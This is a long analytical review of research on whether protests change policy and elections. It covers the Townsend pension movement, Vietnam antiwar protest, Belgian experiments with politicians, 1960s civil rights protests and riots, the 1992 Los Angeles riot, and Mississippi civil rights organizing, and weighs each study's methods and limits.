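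Roosevelt had appointed a committee to draft social insurance legislation in June 1934, before most of the Townsend clubs existed, so some kind of pension law would probably have passed without them. The clubs more plausibly influenced how generous the program was and how fast it grew. Congress amended the Social Security Act in 1939, for example, while the clubs were still pressing for more. National history can't show how much the clubs contributed, because there is no comparable case without them.

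### Political mediation

Each of the 48 states ran its own Old Age Assistance program. In *Age for Leisure?* (2005), Amenta, Caren and Olasky used the differences between these programs in the 1930s and 1940s to study what the pension movement had achieved. They also examined a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions for senior citizens. Both analyses controlled for public opinion, which many earlier studies had ignored. This reduces selection bias, since the movement's clubs may have formed mostly in states whose voters already wanted high pensions.

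The study tested the theory of political mediation, which holds that politicians help a movement when they think it can help or hurt them, usually at the next election. If a governor already favors pensions and her party would gain from the votes of grateful old people, a full hall and a stack of petitions may be enough to show her that the votes are there. A governor who is hostile, or who sees no advantage in winning over the old, can ignore the same petitions, so the movement has to threaten something he values, usually his seat. *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, a study of the Townsend movement in California, states that organizing and limited protest bring benefits in favorable political circumstances, while less favorable ones require more assertive action.

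"Assertive" tactics here include lawful, non-disruptive ones, such as campaigning to unseat a senator. American movements have often supported friendly candidates and opposed unfriendly ones based on their voting records, regardless of party, and have avoided tying themselves to one party so as not to lose members. In some states they can also bypass a hostile legislature by putting a proposal to a referendum.

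If the theory is right, a tactic's average effect can mislead. As an invented example, suppose petitions add $4 to the monthly pension in the 24 states with friendly officials and nothing in the 24 with hostile ones. Pooling all the states would give an average effect of $2, which is wrong for every state. An organizer in a hostile state would overestimate her chances, and one in a friendly state might give up on a tactic that works.

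Amenta and colleagues cite the 2005 study as evidence that a movement can influence how individual legislators vote on a bill whose content is already fixed. Most research finds protest strongest at an earlier stage. The theory as a whole says that results depend on a combination of a favorable setting, a large membership and assertive action, and the evidence for it is harder to judge. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, and 48 states spread evenly over them would leave only six in each. The theory is also hard to disprove if a researcher can call the setting favorable wherever the movement won. A real test requires defining "favorable" in advance, for instance by which party held the legislature.

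### Antiwar protest and roll-call votes

The pension clubs mostly used conventional tactics. The movement against the Vietnam War used nearly every kind of protest, from letters and vigils to draft-card burning and riots, and an estimated 6 million Americans took part. In *The War at Home* (2002), the sociologists Doug McAdam and Yang Su used this variety to study whether different kinds of protest had different effects on the same legislature.

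They coded antiwar protests from reports in the *New York Times*, counted House and Senate roll-call votes on the war from 1965 to 1973, and used a time-series analysis to test whether changes in protest went along with changes in voting. They measured large demonstrations separately from extreme protest, meaning events where demonstrators were violent or damaged property. They also distinguished the pace of voting, or how often Congress voted on the war, from its direction, or how likely the votes were to have a pro-peace outcome.

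McAdam and Su tested three ideas about how protest might affect Congress. The first was that lawmakers give way to restore order, so extreme protest should push Congress toward peace. The second was Lohmann's signaling model, in which violent protest is a poor guide to what moderate citizens think, so it should reduce both the pace and the pro-peace direction of voting. Large, moderate demonstrations should have a positive effect. The third was that protest changed public opinion, which then changed votes. The results gave mixed support to all three, but extreme protest and large, moderate demonstrations had opposite effects.

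| Kind of protest | Pace of voting on the war | Likelihood of a pro-peace result |
|---|---|---|
| Violence by demonstrators or property damage | Slower | Higher |
| Large demonstrations | Faster | Lower |

Neither theory predicted this combination of results. Large marches led Congress to vote on the war more often, as signaling theory implies, but the votes tended to go against the marchers. Riots shifted votes toward the protesters' position, as disruption theory predicts, but led Congress to vote on the war less often.

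A movement's net gain depends on both the number of votes and the share that go its way. In another invented example, Congress would normally hold 10 votes on the war in a year, 4 of them with a pro-peace result. After a year of big marches it might hold 14 votes, with 30 percent going the movement's way, and after a year of riots 7 votes, with 60 percent. Either way the movement gets about 4.2 pro-peace results, close to the 4 it would have had without protest. Marches would look more effective in a study that measured only the number of votes, and riots would look more effective in one that measured only their direction.

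The statistics fit at least two possible explanations for this pattern but don't prove either. After a huge march, supporters of the war may have forced votes of their own to show that they stood by the troops. After a riot, leaders may have kept the war off the floor unless the pro-peace side already had enough votes to win.

The bigger weakness is that the war itself drove both the protests and the votes. When President Nixon sent troops into Cambodia in the spring of 1970, students struck on campuses across the country, and in June the Senate voted to cut off money for operations there. The Senate was reacting to the invasion as well as to the students. The results also depend on which events the *Times* chose to report, and newspapers favor large ones. I therefore put little weight on the claim that riots made Congress more dovish. The finding that the pace and direction of voting can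 change in opposite ways is more useful, because it shows that a burst of legislative activity may not be progress.

### Belgian politicians and the news clips

An experiment avoids the problem of wars and protests happening at the same time. Wouters and Walgrave, whose results for crowd size and unity were discussed earlier, used one to test the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that protests influence those in power when the protesters display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which he shortened to WUNC. Worthy protesters behave like respectable citizens, united protesters agree on what they want, and committed protesters show that they will not go away. Numbers are how many people turn up.

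Between March and May 2015, Wouters and Walgrave had researchers visit 269 Belgian politicians in their offices. Of these, 251 were members of the national or regional parliaments, 12 were ministers and 6 were party leaders. Nearly two thirds of those invited took part, a very high rate for such busy people. Each watched two fictional television reports, about a minute long and carrying the public broadcaster's logo, on a demonstration for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure. The demand was the same in every version, but the researchers varied the footage and the voiceover. After each clip the politicians rated, from 0 to 10, how interested they were in the issue and whether they would mention the protest to colleagues (salience), how far they sympathized and agreed with the protesters (position), and whether they would speak out publicly or act in parliament (intended action).

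The table gives the change in rating when a clip showed the strong version of a feature instead of the weak one. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Salience | Position | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, arrests | Calm and peaceful | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Unity | Different demands, including peace in Syria | One clear message | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
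| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second protest in ten days, another next week | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Unity and numbers affected politicians' ratings of salience, agreement and willingness to act. Peaceful behavior made politicians agree more with the protesters, but not noticeably more willing to act. Commitment had a marginal effect on salience, and only because politicians were more likely to bring the protest up in conversation.

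The effects are small. A protest that was strong on all four features scored 6.4 for position, against 5.3 for one that was weak on all four. The politicians' own views mattered far more. The model predicts a position rating of 8.6 for a left-wing, French-speaking specialist in asylum who already took the asylum-seekers' side, and 2.4 for that politician's exact opposite. The gap between the strongest and weakest protests is less than a fifth of the gap between those two politicians. Asylum was already a contested issue in Belgium, though, and politicians may be easier to move on newer issues.

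Wouters and Walgrave also checked whether the protest features worked better on some politicians than on others. They tested 48 combinations of features and politicians' characteristics, and none was significant. This can be consistent with political mediation, which says that context matters a great deal, because the same shift in opinion can have very different results depending on where politicians start. If members of parliament vote for a reform once their rating passes 5, a protest that adds 1.1 points will win over only those who began between 3.9 and 5. A parliament with many members in that range would change its vote, while one where most members sit at 2 would not, even though every member in both had moved by the same amount. The sample may also have been too small to detect modest differences between groups.

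The experiment has other limits. The researchers varied the size of the crowd together with whether it beat expectations, so it is unclear which one the politicians responded to. In Lohmann's model, they should respond to the surprise. Each politician also saw two clips that were opposites in every respect, which may have made the contrasts more obvious than they would be on the evening news. The violence was also mild, with a few broken windows and some pushing.

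Other studies support the result for unity more clearly than the one for size. Fassiotto and Soule, in *Loud and Clear* (2017), found that protests with a focused message were more likely to affect lawmakers than protests with a scattered one. In Leuschner's larger experiment, *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, 1,003 local politicians read scenarios that varied a protest's size, its peacefulness and how easy its demand was to act on. The politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests. Large protests had a narrower effect, mostly on the agenda of the politician's party.

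### Why the agenda is easier to move than the law

Larger protests got an issue onto a party's agenda in that experiment and onto the floor of Congress in the Vietnam study, but neither result was a change in the law. *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, by Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, found the same kind of influence outside the laboratory. In six West European countries, members of parliament asked more questions about an issue when protest on it received more media coverage.

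A member of parliament can ask a question without any colleague's agreement, and the question commits the government to nothing. An American bill needs a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature, and the people who must approve it are also hearing from their parties, donors and voters. Large memberships and broad slogans help a movement get attention, but they can become a burden when people have to agree on the details of a bill.

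Effects on the agenda are also easier to detect than effects on legislation, even when protest raises the chance of a hearing and the chance of passage by the same proportion. If protest doubled a bill's chance of getting a hearing from 10 to 20 percent, and 5 percent of bills that got a hearing became law, the chance of passage would also double, but only from 0.5 to 1 percent. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the change in hearings, a researcher would need about 200 bills with protest and 200 without. To detect the change in laws, she would need about 4,700 of each. Few issues have produced that many bills, so a study that finds no effect on legislation often had little chance of finding one.

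Some researchers have still found effects on laws. Wouters and Walgrave cite earlier work on Belgium in the 1990s, which found that large demonstrations affected legislation on a wide range of issues. In *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System*, the political scientist Gregory Petrow studied several American movements together. He reasoned that studies of one movement and one policy mostly find nothing, but that civil rights, peace and women's groups may jointly send a signal that would be too weak to notice from any one of them. He counted the participants in liberal protests in Washington in each quarter from 1972 to 1995, excluding protests about abortion, and compared the totals with later public opinion and votes in Congress.

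Every million participants was associated with a shift in public opinion of about 4 points, on a 100-point scale, toward wanting a more active government, and a shift of about 2 points toward liberal positions in House and Senate voting. The effect on voting was larger when Democrats had gained seats, as political mediation would predict. Petrow found no direct effect of protest on the laws Congress passed, but did find an indirect effect, through public opinion and the Senate, of about 1 point per million participants. That is small, but it would be an unusually large change because the ideological direction of American law moves so slowly. The number of protests, unlike the number of participants, made no difference to any of these outcomes.

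These results are fragile. Petrow used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass, and accepted some results at the lenient 10 percent level. He chose to count protests in Washington after a nationwide count of liberal protests had found no effect. He also never ran the same models on one movement at a time, so the claim that combining movements makes the difference rests on a comparison with other studies, which used different methods.

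In most quarters almost nobody marched in Washington, so the results depend mostly on a few very large events, and the counts for those are rough. The Million Man March of 1995 appears as 800,000 people because the data count a crowd of 400,000 on each of two days. The largest total, 1.6 million, comes from the spring of 1993, when the march for gay rights took place. By Petrow's estimate, that turnout would have moved public opinion 6.4 points in a liberal direction, but in November 1994 voters gave the Republicans control of both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years.

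## Civil rights protests, riots and white voters in the 1960s

The best-known American evidence on whether protest changes votes comes from the 1960s. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, who had just signed the Civil Rights Act, won in a landslide. Four years later Richard Nixon beat Johnson's vice president, Hubert Humphrey, on a promise of law and order. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow argued that Black protesters contributed to both results, because peaceful protest won white votes for the Democrats and rioting lost them.

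### How protesters' conduct changes the news

Wasow's theory centers on press coverage. Activists stage events that put their issue in the news and affect how reporters describe it, which he calls agenda seeding. They can't control whether the police attack them. In his model, their own conduct still largely determines what the story is about, and violence by either side also brings more coverage.

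| Protesters | Police and vigilantes | Coverage the model predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Restrained | Usually less, about rights | March on Washington, 1963 |
| Peaceful | Violent | More, about rights | Selma, Alabama, 1965 |
| Violent | Restrained | More, about disorder | Albany, Georgia, 1962 |
| Violent | Violent | More, about disorder | Watts, Los Angeles, 1965 |

Civil rights organizers planned protests with news coverage in mind. They often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief held his men back. When some of the crowd threw bricks and bottles in July 1962, the *New York Times* reported it on the front page, and Martin Luther King and other leaders called off further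 protests and declared a day of penance.

Wasow collected 274,950 front-page headlines that seven newspapers published between 1960 and 1972. Headlines about civil rights rose and fell with peaceful protest, and headlines about riots rose and fell with violent protest. He also took a random sample of 500 Black-led protests and compared 3,213 articles about them. "March" was about two and a half times as common in articles about peaceful events, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. Coverage still used the language of rights when only the police were violent. Part of the difference in wording is unavoidable, because reporters covering a shooting will write "shot" whatever they think of the cause. The wording is therefore good evidence that the subject of the news changed, but weaker evidence about reporters' sympathies.

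Public concern followed a similar course. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, then fell quickly. The share who named crime or riots, which Wasow groups as "social control," reached about 41 percent in August 1967.

Wasow used Granger tests, which check whether one series of numbers helps to forecast another, to see whether protests came before changes in news coverage, speeches in Congress and public opinion. Peaceful protest helped to predict the next day's civil rights headlines and speeches in Congress, and later polls. Violent protest helped to predict headlines and speeches about riots, but not public concern about social control, which in his theory turns voters against the Democrats. The polls were infrequent and he had to estimate opinion in the months between them,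 so the test may have been too coarse to detect a real effect. He also had no county-level record of 1960s news, so he could not check whether the counties with the most riot coverage were the ones that changed their votes.

### Protests near a county and its vote

For peaceful protests, Wasow used a database drawn from the *New York Times*. For violent ones, he also used a catalog of Black-led events with at least 30 participants and either detectable injuries or property damage. He treated a county as exposed if a protest was within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election, because local media would probably have covered it. Since county vote totals combine Black and white voters, he looked closely at counties at least 90 percent white.

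| Protests | Method | Change in Democratic share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, elections of 1964 to 1972 | Change over time in exposed and unexposed counties | +1.6 |
| Violent, elections of 1964 to 1972 | Change over time in exposed and unexposed counties | −2.2 to −5.4 |
| Riots of April 1968 | Comparison of similar counties in November 1968 | −1.6 to −1.8 |
| Riots of April 1968 | Rain as an instrumental variable | −5.6 to −7.9 |

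In some of the comparisons over time, Wasow matched exposed counties to unexposed ones with similar populations and similar shares of Black, foreign-born and urban residents. He still had to assume that vote shares in the matched counties would have changed by the same amount without the protests, and the estimate for peaceful protest depends entirely on this assumption. It is a strong assumption for these years, because white voters were leaving the Democrats over race, crime and Vietnam at different speeds in different places.

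### Rain in April 1968

King's murder on April 4, 1968 set off a wave of riots. Wasow counted 137 that month, about 95 percent in the week after the murder. He used rainfall near each county as an instrumental variable for rioting. Counties with more rain that week had less rioting nearby, and the Democrats did better there in November. Rain in the days before the murder or in the rest of April, when there were few riots, had no clear relation to the vote. If counties with wet springs had just been more loyal to the Democrats, rain in those other weeks should have predicted the vote too.

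The estimate is valid only if rain that week affected November's votes by preventing riots and in no other way. But rain would also have reduced attendance at the memorial marches for King, and Wasow's main database has only 18 peaceful Black-led protests in the four weeks after the murder. Rain may have made riots smaller as well as rarer. The calculation would then overstate the effect of one riot, because it attributes the whole difference in votes to whether a riot took place.

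A week's rain also comes from a few large weather systems, so neighboring counties get wet together. Hundreds of counties therefore provide far fewer independent comparisons, which matters because regions differed sharply in that election. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* lists 194 potential side effects of weather that could cause problems in other research too.

The rainfall estimates are more than three times as large as those from comparing similar counties. Both methods indicate that riots reduced the Democratic vote, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. *Do Protests Work?*, a 2025 review of natural experiments on protest, rates the evidence on riots as medium in quality. It rates the evidence that peaceful protest helped the Democrats as low, because no natural experiment supports that claim.

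### Would Humphrey have won?

Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots. In every exposed county he shifted about 1.96 percentage points from Nixon to Humphrey, a figure from the lower end of his estimates. Humphrey won about 75 percent of the simulations. In the most common outcome, he carried Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio in addition to the states he actually won, for 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed.

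The 75 percent is not the probability that riots elected Nixon, because the simulation assumes an effect of about 1.96 points and varies it only slightly, while Wasow's published range is 1.5 to 7.9 points. It also applies a figure from overwhelmingly white counties to every exposed county, including big cities with many Black voters. The scenario also has King survive, which would have changed much besides the number of riots.

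The result also depends on where Humphrey's extra votes come from. George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama, ran as a third candidate, also campaigned on law and order, and took roughly 8 to 13 percent of the vote in those five states. A voter who switches from Nixon to Humphrey narrows the gap between them by two votes, while one who switches from Wallace to Humphrey narrows it by one.

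Nixon carried Missouri by about 1 point, New Jersey and Ohio by a little over 2, Illinois by about 3 and Delaware by about 3.5. If Humphrey's extra votes come from Nixon, the gap in a fully exposed state closes by 3.9 points, enough for Humphrey to win all five. If they come from Wallace, it closes by just under 2 points, and Humphrey wins only Missouri. Nixon would then have kept 289 electoral votes and the presidency. Wasow's regressions measured only the Democratic share, so they don't identify which candidate gained the votes Humphrey lost. The evidence that riots lost the Democrats white votes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

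### Votes and laws after the riots

In *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research?* (2020), Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, accepted Wasow's numbers but disputed his interpretation. Robinson objected to judging Black protesters by whether Humphrey won, since Humphrey had defended the Vietnam War and posed arm in arm with Georgia's segregationist governor. He doubted that the rioters were trying to elect a Democratic president, since they already had one. He also argued that most riots broke out in anger, without anyone choosing them as a tactic.

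According to Robinson, Wasow replied that Robinson had made errors, misstated King's beliefs and rejected findings that did not suit his politics. The historian Heather Ann Thompson raised a related concern in an interview with Matthews, *How Today’s Protests Compare to 1968, Explained by a Historian*, where she said it was unhelpful to treat backlash as the activists' fault.

A riot can reduce a party's vote whether or not anyone planned it, so these objections do not affect the estimates. They do limit the practical lesson, because organizers can train their marchers to stay peaceful but can't control whether a city riots after a murder.

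Robinson's point about outcomes is stronger, because riots were sometimes followed by laws that helped Black Americans. *Republican Party and the Long Hot Summer of 1967*, a historical study, describes how Congress abruptly changed course after that summer's riots. With the help of moderate Republicans, it passed a rat-extermination bill and other urban funding that it had blocked. In April 1968, a week after King's murder, Congress passed the Fair Housing Act, though conservatives got an anti-riot provision into the same legislation. The timing alone doesn't prove that the riots caused either result, but judging the riots only by Humphrey's votes would leave out both.

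Wasow also cites earlier research that linked the riots to higher welfare spending and affirmative action. He suggests that violence may win such concessions while raising the risk of lasting punitive laws.

### The Los Angeles riot of 1992

A later riot seems to have moved nearby voters toward the protesters' side. On April 29, 1992, a jury acquitted four white Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The days of rioting that followed left 54 people dead. Less than five weeks later, Californians voted on two ballot measures, one to fund public schools and one to fund universities. They had voted on two similar measures in June 1990.

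Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019), in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, made a difference-in-differences comparison of the two pairs, subtracting the change in support for university spending from the change in support for school spending. They reasoned that voters would associate public schools, but not universities, with the needs of the neighborhoods where the riots took place.

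Support for schools rose by 4.9 points on this measure across 1,676 voting precincts in the Los Angeles basin, within about 20 miles of where the riot began. The researchers estimated the rise at 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters. It was generally larger closer to the riot. In San Diego and San Francisco, where people had seen the same beating and verdict on television, the measure fell by less than a point.

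Most of the gain seems to have come from bringing in new voters. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the basin registered to vote, compared with an average of 3,614 a week over the previous 20 weeks. Officials had extended the registration deadline because of the riot, which explains some of the increase, but the increase was large even compared with those in other elections. The new registrants were more likely than people who registered the week before to be Black, to live near the riot and to choose the Democratic Party. A survey already under way at the time found no change in Black residents' views on education spending, so the riot probably mobilized supporters without persuading many people. In 2004 the new registrants still voted about as regularly as people who had registered just before the riot.

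The study's weak point is its comparison with universities, because with only two elections, Enos and colleagues could not check whether support for schools and for universities had moved together before the riot. School spending is also a rather indirect measure of what the rioters wanted, since their immediate grievance was police brutality.

### Why both results can hold

The equivalent figure for Los Angeles County as a whole is a rise of only 0.3 points. If the researchers computed both figures the same way, people outside the basin, including those in the San Fernando Valley and the desert suburbs, must have moved away from school spending, offsetting part of the rise in the basin.

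This would fit Wasow's results, which come mainly from overwhelmingly white counties within 100 miles of a riot. These counties had few Black residents to mobilize, and their white residents mostly knew about the riots from the news. White people in the Los Angeles basin had more reason to know about conditions in the riot area, or to want to prevent another riot. Suppose a riot raises support for a measure by 5 points among the tenth of a state's voters who live nearby, and lowers it by 2 points among everyone else. Support rises in the city but falls by 1.3 points statewide. A city council might reasonably make concessions after a riot that also helped defeat its allies in the state capital.

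Voters were also deciding different things. *How Urban Riots Influence Political Behavior*, a study of voting after the 2011 London riots, notes that people can change their view on an issue without changing their choice of candidate. A white voter in Los Angeles could vote to fund new classrooms in June and for a law-and-order candidate in November.

The periods also differ. Wasow's data cover more than 750 Black-led protests that turned violent, and he allows that a smaller number might have had a different effect. Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s riots came near the century's peak of racial tension and were far more destructive than recent ones. The time between a riot and a vote may matter too. After the George Floyd protests of 2020, early signs of a conservative backlash had reversed by November, according to PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked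 a short-term conservative backlash*. Neither Wasow nor Enos and colleagues measured both a presidential vote and a local ballot measure after the same riot, so their studies can't show which of these differences matters most.

### Counties with civil rights protests, fifty years later

Peaceful protest may have effects that outlast an election. Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, compared white respondents in national surveys from 2006 to 2011. Those in counties that had civil rights protests in the early 1960s expressed less racial resentment, were more likely to be Democrats, and were about 2 percentage points more likely to support affirmative action.

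Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, traced much of this gap to selection bias. Students were central to the movement, and counties with many students and graduates in 1960 still have more liberal white residents today. They estimated that the chance that the *New York Times* reported a protest was 6 percent in a county with 100 college students and 62 percent in one with 25,000. Soumyajit Mazumder's analysis had left out college education. When they added it, along with several other county characteristics, the effect on support for affirmative action fell from 2.0 points to 1.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Only one of the nine combinations of outcome and protest measure they tested remained significant.

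The estimates were positive in all 486 versions of the affirmative action model, so a small lasting effect remains possible. The *Times* also missed many protests. Of 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins in spring 1960, 20 had no civil rights protest in the paper's reports for those months. Such omissions can cause counties with protests to be counted as having none, which could hide part of a real effect.

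Biggs and colleagues also questioned why the effect should be local at all. Organizers in Birmingham and Selma wanted viewers hundreds of miles away to see police violence and press the federal government to act, and often did not expect to persuade white people nearby. Wasow's estimate of 1.6 points for peaceful protest may therefore be too low, since a county comparison misses most of what Selma's marchers achieved through national television. It could also be too high, because Wasow controlled for high school graduates but not for college students, and college counties may have been moving toward the Democrats anyway.

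## Mississippi and the value of lasting local organization

The civil rights movement left behind local organizations that could keep pressing officials after the marches stopped. The sociologist Kenneth Andrews, a co-author of the critique of Mazumder's findings, studied whether Mississippi counties where activists built strong local movements in the early 1960s later fared differently in antipoverty programs, elections and schools. He measured something close to organizational capacity, a movement's lasting ability to act, which consists of trained leaders, local groups, money and committed members.

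### Measuring organization instead of marches

In 1964, fewer than 5 percent of Black Mississippians had managed to register to vote (Hartford, 2004, *Freedom Summer 1964*). Activists worked county by county to change this. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) sent organizers to live in rural towns, and the NAACP, the oldest national civil rights group, had chapters in some of them. In 1963 and 1964, activists ran Freedom Votes, mock elections for Black residents whom the state kept off the rolls. In the summer of 1964, hundreds of volunteers, mostly white students from the North, joined a registration drive called Freedom Summer.

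In *Local Civil Rights Struggles and School Desegregation*, Andrews (2004) gave each Mississippi county one point for each of seven signs of civil rights activity between 1961 and 1966. The signs were a SNCC or CORE project before Freedom Summer, an NAACP chapter in 1963, an NAACP chapter in 1966, a 1965 chapter of the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party (a rival to the state's segregationist Democrats), and participation in Freedom Summer and in each of the two Freedom Votes. He called the movements sustained in the 19 counties with five or more points and episodic in the 27 with two to four. The other 35 counties had one point or none. He left out Hinds County, which contains the state capital, because its large population distorted the estimates.

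The index does not count marches or marchers, so a county could have seven points without ever holding a large demonstration. But it does not fully separate local organization from mass participation, because the Freedom Votes were partly exercises in turnout and counties with many chapters presumably had many protests too.

### Poverty programs and elections

The Community Action Program, part of President Johnson's War on Poverty, sent federal money to local agencies that were supposed to give poor residents a say. Andrews's 2001 article *Social Movements and Policy Implementation* combined statistics on Mississippi's counties from 1965 to 1971 with case studies. Counties with strong "movement infrastructures," his term for local leaders, organizations and resources, got more Community Action funding. White officials at first kept activists out by setting up the agencies without them. Where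 the movement was strong, activists later joined the decision-making bodies and influenced what the programs did. The law was the same in every county, so these differences arose during implementation.

Folwell concludes in *The War on Poverty in Mississippi* that antipoverty programs sometimes helped empower Black Mississippians but more often provoked white resistance, and that white Mississippians used the programs to marginalize Black political power. She describes the state as a whole, whereas Andrews compared counties, so strong local movements may still have done better than weak ones, even if most of them struggled.

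In *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, Banerjee, Young and Schwartz examined antipoverty funding from 1965 to 1968 in all 736 counties of eight Southern states. They found that the antipoverty program was most fully implemented where Black protest was strongest, and that disrupting white-owned businesses was an effective way to get funding. Electoral considerations mattered little without pressure from an organized movement. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty Spending* (2020) reports that counties where the movement was active received almost 50 percent more money.

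These results support the link between local movements and funding, but they make it harder to credit organization in particular, because the researchers measured protest and the same people often ran both the chapter and the boycott. The finding about businesses also fits a rival theory from Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward. Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven's Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* recounts their 1963 argument that poor people have few ordinary political resources and get their leverage from boycotts, sit-ins and rent strikes. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they argued that organizers who concentrate on building membership groups can waste the short periods when disruption would win most.

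Local movements took longer to affect elections than to affect poverty programs. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought a rapid rise in Black registration, but Black candidates won few offices for years, partly because white officials changed district lines and election rules. Andrews found that civil rights groups began to break down these legal barriers by the late 1970s, and that communities with sustained movements took advantage. According to *Soc 924*, University of Wisconsin–Madison course notes on his 2004 book, earlier mobilization helped explain the election of Black officials even after he controlled for the Black share of the population and for Black candidacies. In 1967, Holmes County, his example of highly successful mobilization, elected Robert Clark, the first Black member of the Mississippi legislature since the nineteenth century.

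### The private schools that white families built

Strong local movements had worse results in schools. Until 1969 most districts had "freedom of choice" plans, which let Black parents ask to move their children to white schools. Few did, since they risked losing their jobs and their children faced harassment. In October 1969 the Supreme Court ended these plans in *Alexander v. Holmes County*, and 30 districts had to desegregate in the middle of the school year. Many white families moved their children to new all-white private academies, where enrollment rose from 5,393 in 1968–69 to 22,919 a year later.

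In Andrews's measure of segregation, 0.48 means that 48 percent of Black students would have to change schools for a racially balanced distribution.

| Local movement, early 1960s | Counties | Segregation, 1968–69 | Segregation, 1970–71 | White children in academies, 1968–69 | White children in academies, 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 19 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 4.4% | 24.1% |
| Episodic | 27 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 5.8% | 21.9% |
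| None | 35 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.8% | 12.4% |

In 1970–71 schools in the sustained counties were 0.22 more segregated than schools in counties without a movement. Andrews interprets this as white resistance to local activism. But the gap was already 0.13 two years earlier, so only 0.09 of it appeared when the courts forced desegregation. The difference in academy enrollment was mostly new, as enrollment rose by 19.7 percentage points in the sustained counties and by 11.6 points in those without a movement.

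The academies were private in name but depended heavily on public money. The state paid $240 a year toward each student's tuition. At one academy in Holmes County, $22,200 of the first $38,831 in tuition came from the state. In Canton, officials reportedly sold 579 public school desks for 50 cents each. One district sold a school building for $1,500 to a buyer who then sold it to a private group for $10. The public schools lost $12 million in state funding because that funding was based on attendance.

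Andrews explains the contrast with the poverty programs partly by who took part in the decisions. Poverty programs had formal channels for community input, which a strong chapter could use. Federal officials negotiated desegregation plans mainly with local school administrators, so activists had no comparable way to influence those plans. Black mobilization also gave white residents a common threat to unite against.

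White residents were organized too. Counties that had a chapter of the segregationist Citizens' Council in the 1950s later had 22.7 percent of white children in academies, compared with 8.4 percent in other counties. The Council ran few academies itself, but its headquarters kept lists of teachers and possible buildings, and its members already knew one another. Andrews (2002), in *Movement–Countermovement Dynamics and the Emergence of New Institutions*, argues that the academies grew out of this earlier organizing. The movement's opponents therefore provide some of the clearest evidence in his research that an organization can outlast its first campaign.

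### Why organizers went where they did

Civil rights groups did not choose counties at random. In Holmes County, Black farmers at Mileston had bought land through a New Deal program, so no white landlord could evict them for going to a meeting. Owning land could have made it easier both to build a chapter in 1963 and to elect a legislator in 1967, even if the chapter did not affect the election.

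Andrews reduced this selection bias in two ways. Most of the outcomes he studied came years after the activity he measured, so they could not have caused it. He also controlled for other county traits, such as the Black share of the population, which was strongly related to academy enrollment, and reports that the movement's relationship to the outcomes remained. But he could control only for traits that someone had recorded, and with 81 counties, it is hard to separate the effects of several traits that tend to occur together.

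Repression further complicates the comparison because a county's hostility may strengthen local organization as well as hinder it. Researchers often assume that repression weakens movements, but Brown (2008), in *Repression, mobilization, and social policy*, found that in Virginia institutional repression, as distinct from repression in particular situations, could unify local movements and help them influence poverty programs.

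### Mobilizing and organizing

Mississippi's chapters did more than collect names. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han tried to identify what such groups do differently, and she distinguished mobilizing from organizing. Mobilizing means getting as many people as possible to take an action, such as signing a petition, usually by making it quick and easy. Organizing means training people to take responsibility and recruit others. An organizer might ask a new volunteer to host a meeting, help her plan it, and talk with her afterwards about what went wrong.

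Han compared local chapters of two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, pairing more and less active chapters that worked in similar communities. The less active chapters tended to rely on a few "lone wolves," who did most of the work themselves. The more active chapters combined mobilizing with organizing, so the choice between the two is less stark than activists sometimes suggest.

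The value of organizing depends on how long leaders stay and how many new ones they train. Suppose, as an invented example, that one group can get 2 percent of its 10,000-person mailing list, or 200 people, to attend a hearing. A second group has 20 trained leaders who each bring 10 people, so it also gets 200. Each year 30 percent of the leaders quit. If the leaders train new ones equal to 60 percent of their number each year, the group has 74 leaders after five years, who can bring about 740 people. If they train only 20 percent, it has 12 leaders, who can bring about 120 people, fewer than the 200 from the mailing list.

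Han later tested part of the mechanism in three randomized field experiments with two national associations, published in 2016. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others or come to meetings when the association approached them in ways that built a relationship. This is good causal evidence about participation, but it doesn't show that the extra participants changed a policy.

*Prisms of the People* (2021), by Han, Elizabeth McKenna and Michelle Oyakawa, examines policy more directly by following organizing campaigns in six states. In Cincinnati, for example, a faith-based group helped win a 2016 ballot measure that raised taxes to pay for preschool and public schools. The book argues that members' commitment to one another, and leaders' accountability to them, let a group bargain and change its plans without losing its base. *Civic Feedbacks*, a related article, adds that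 how a group engages its members affects which relationships its leaders can form with elites and whether members will take up new issues.

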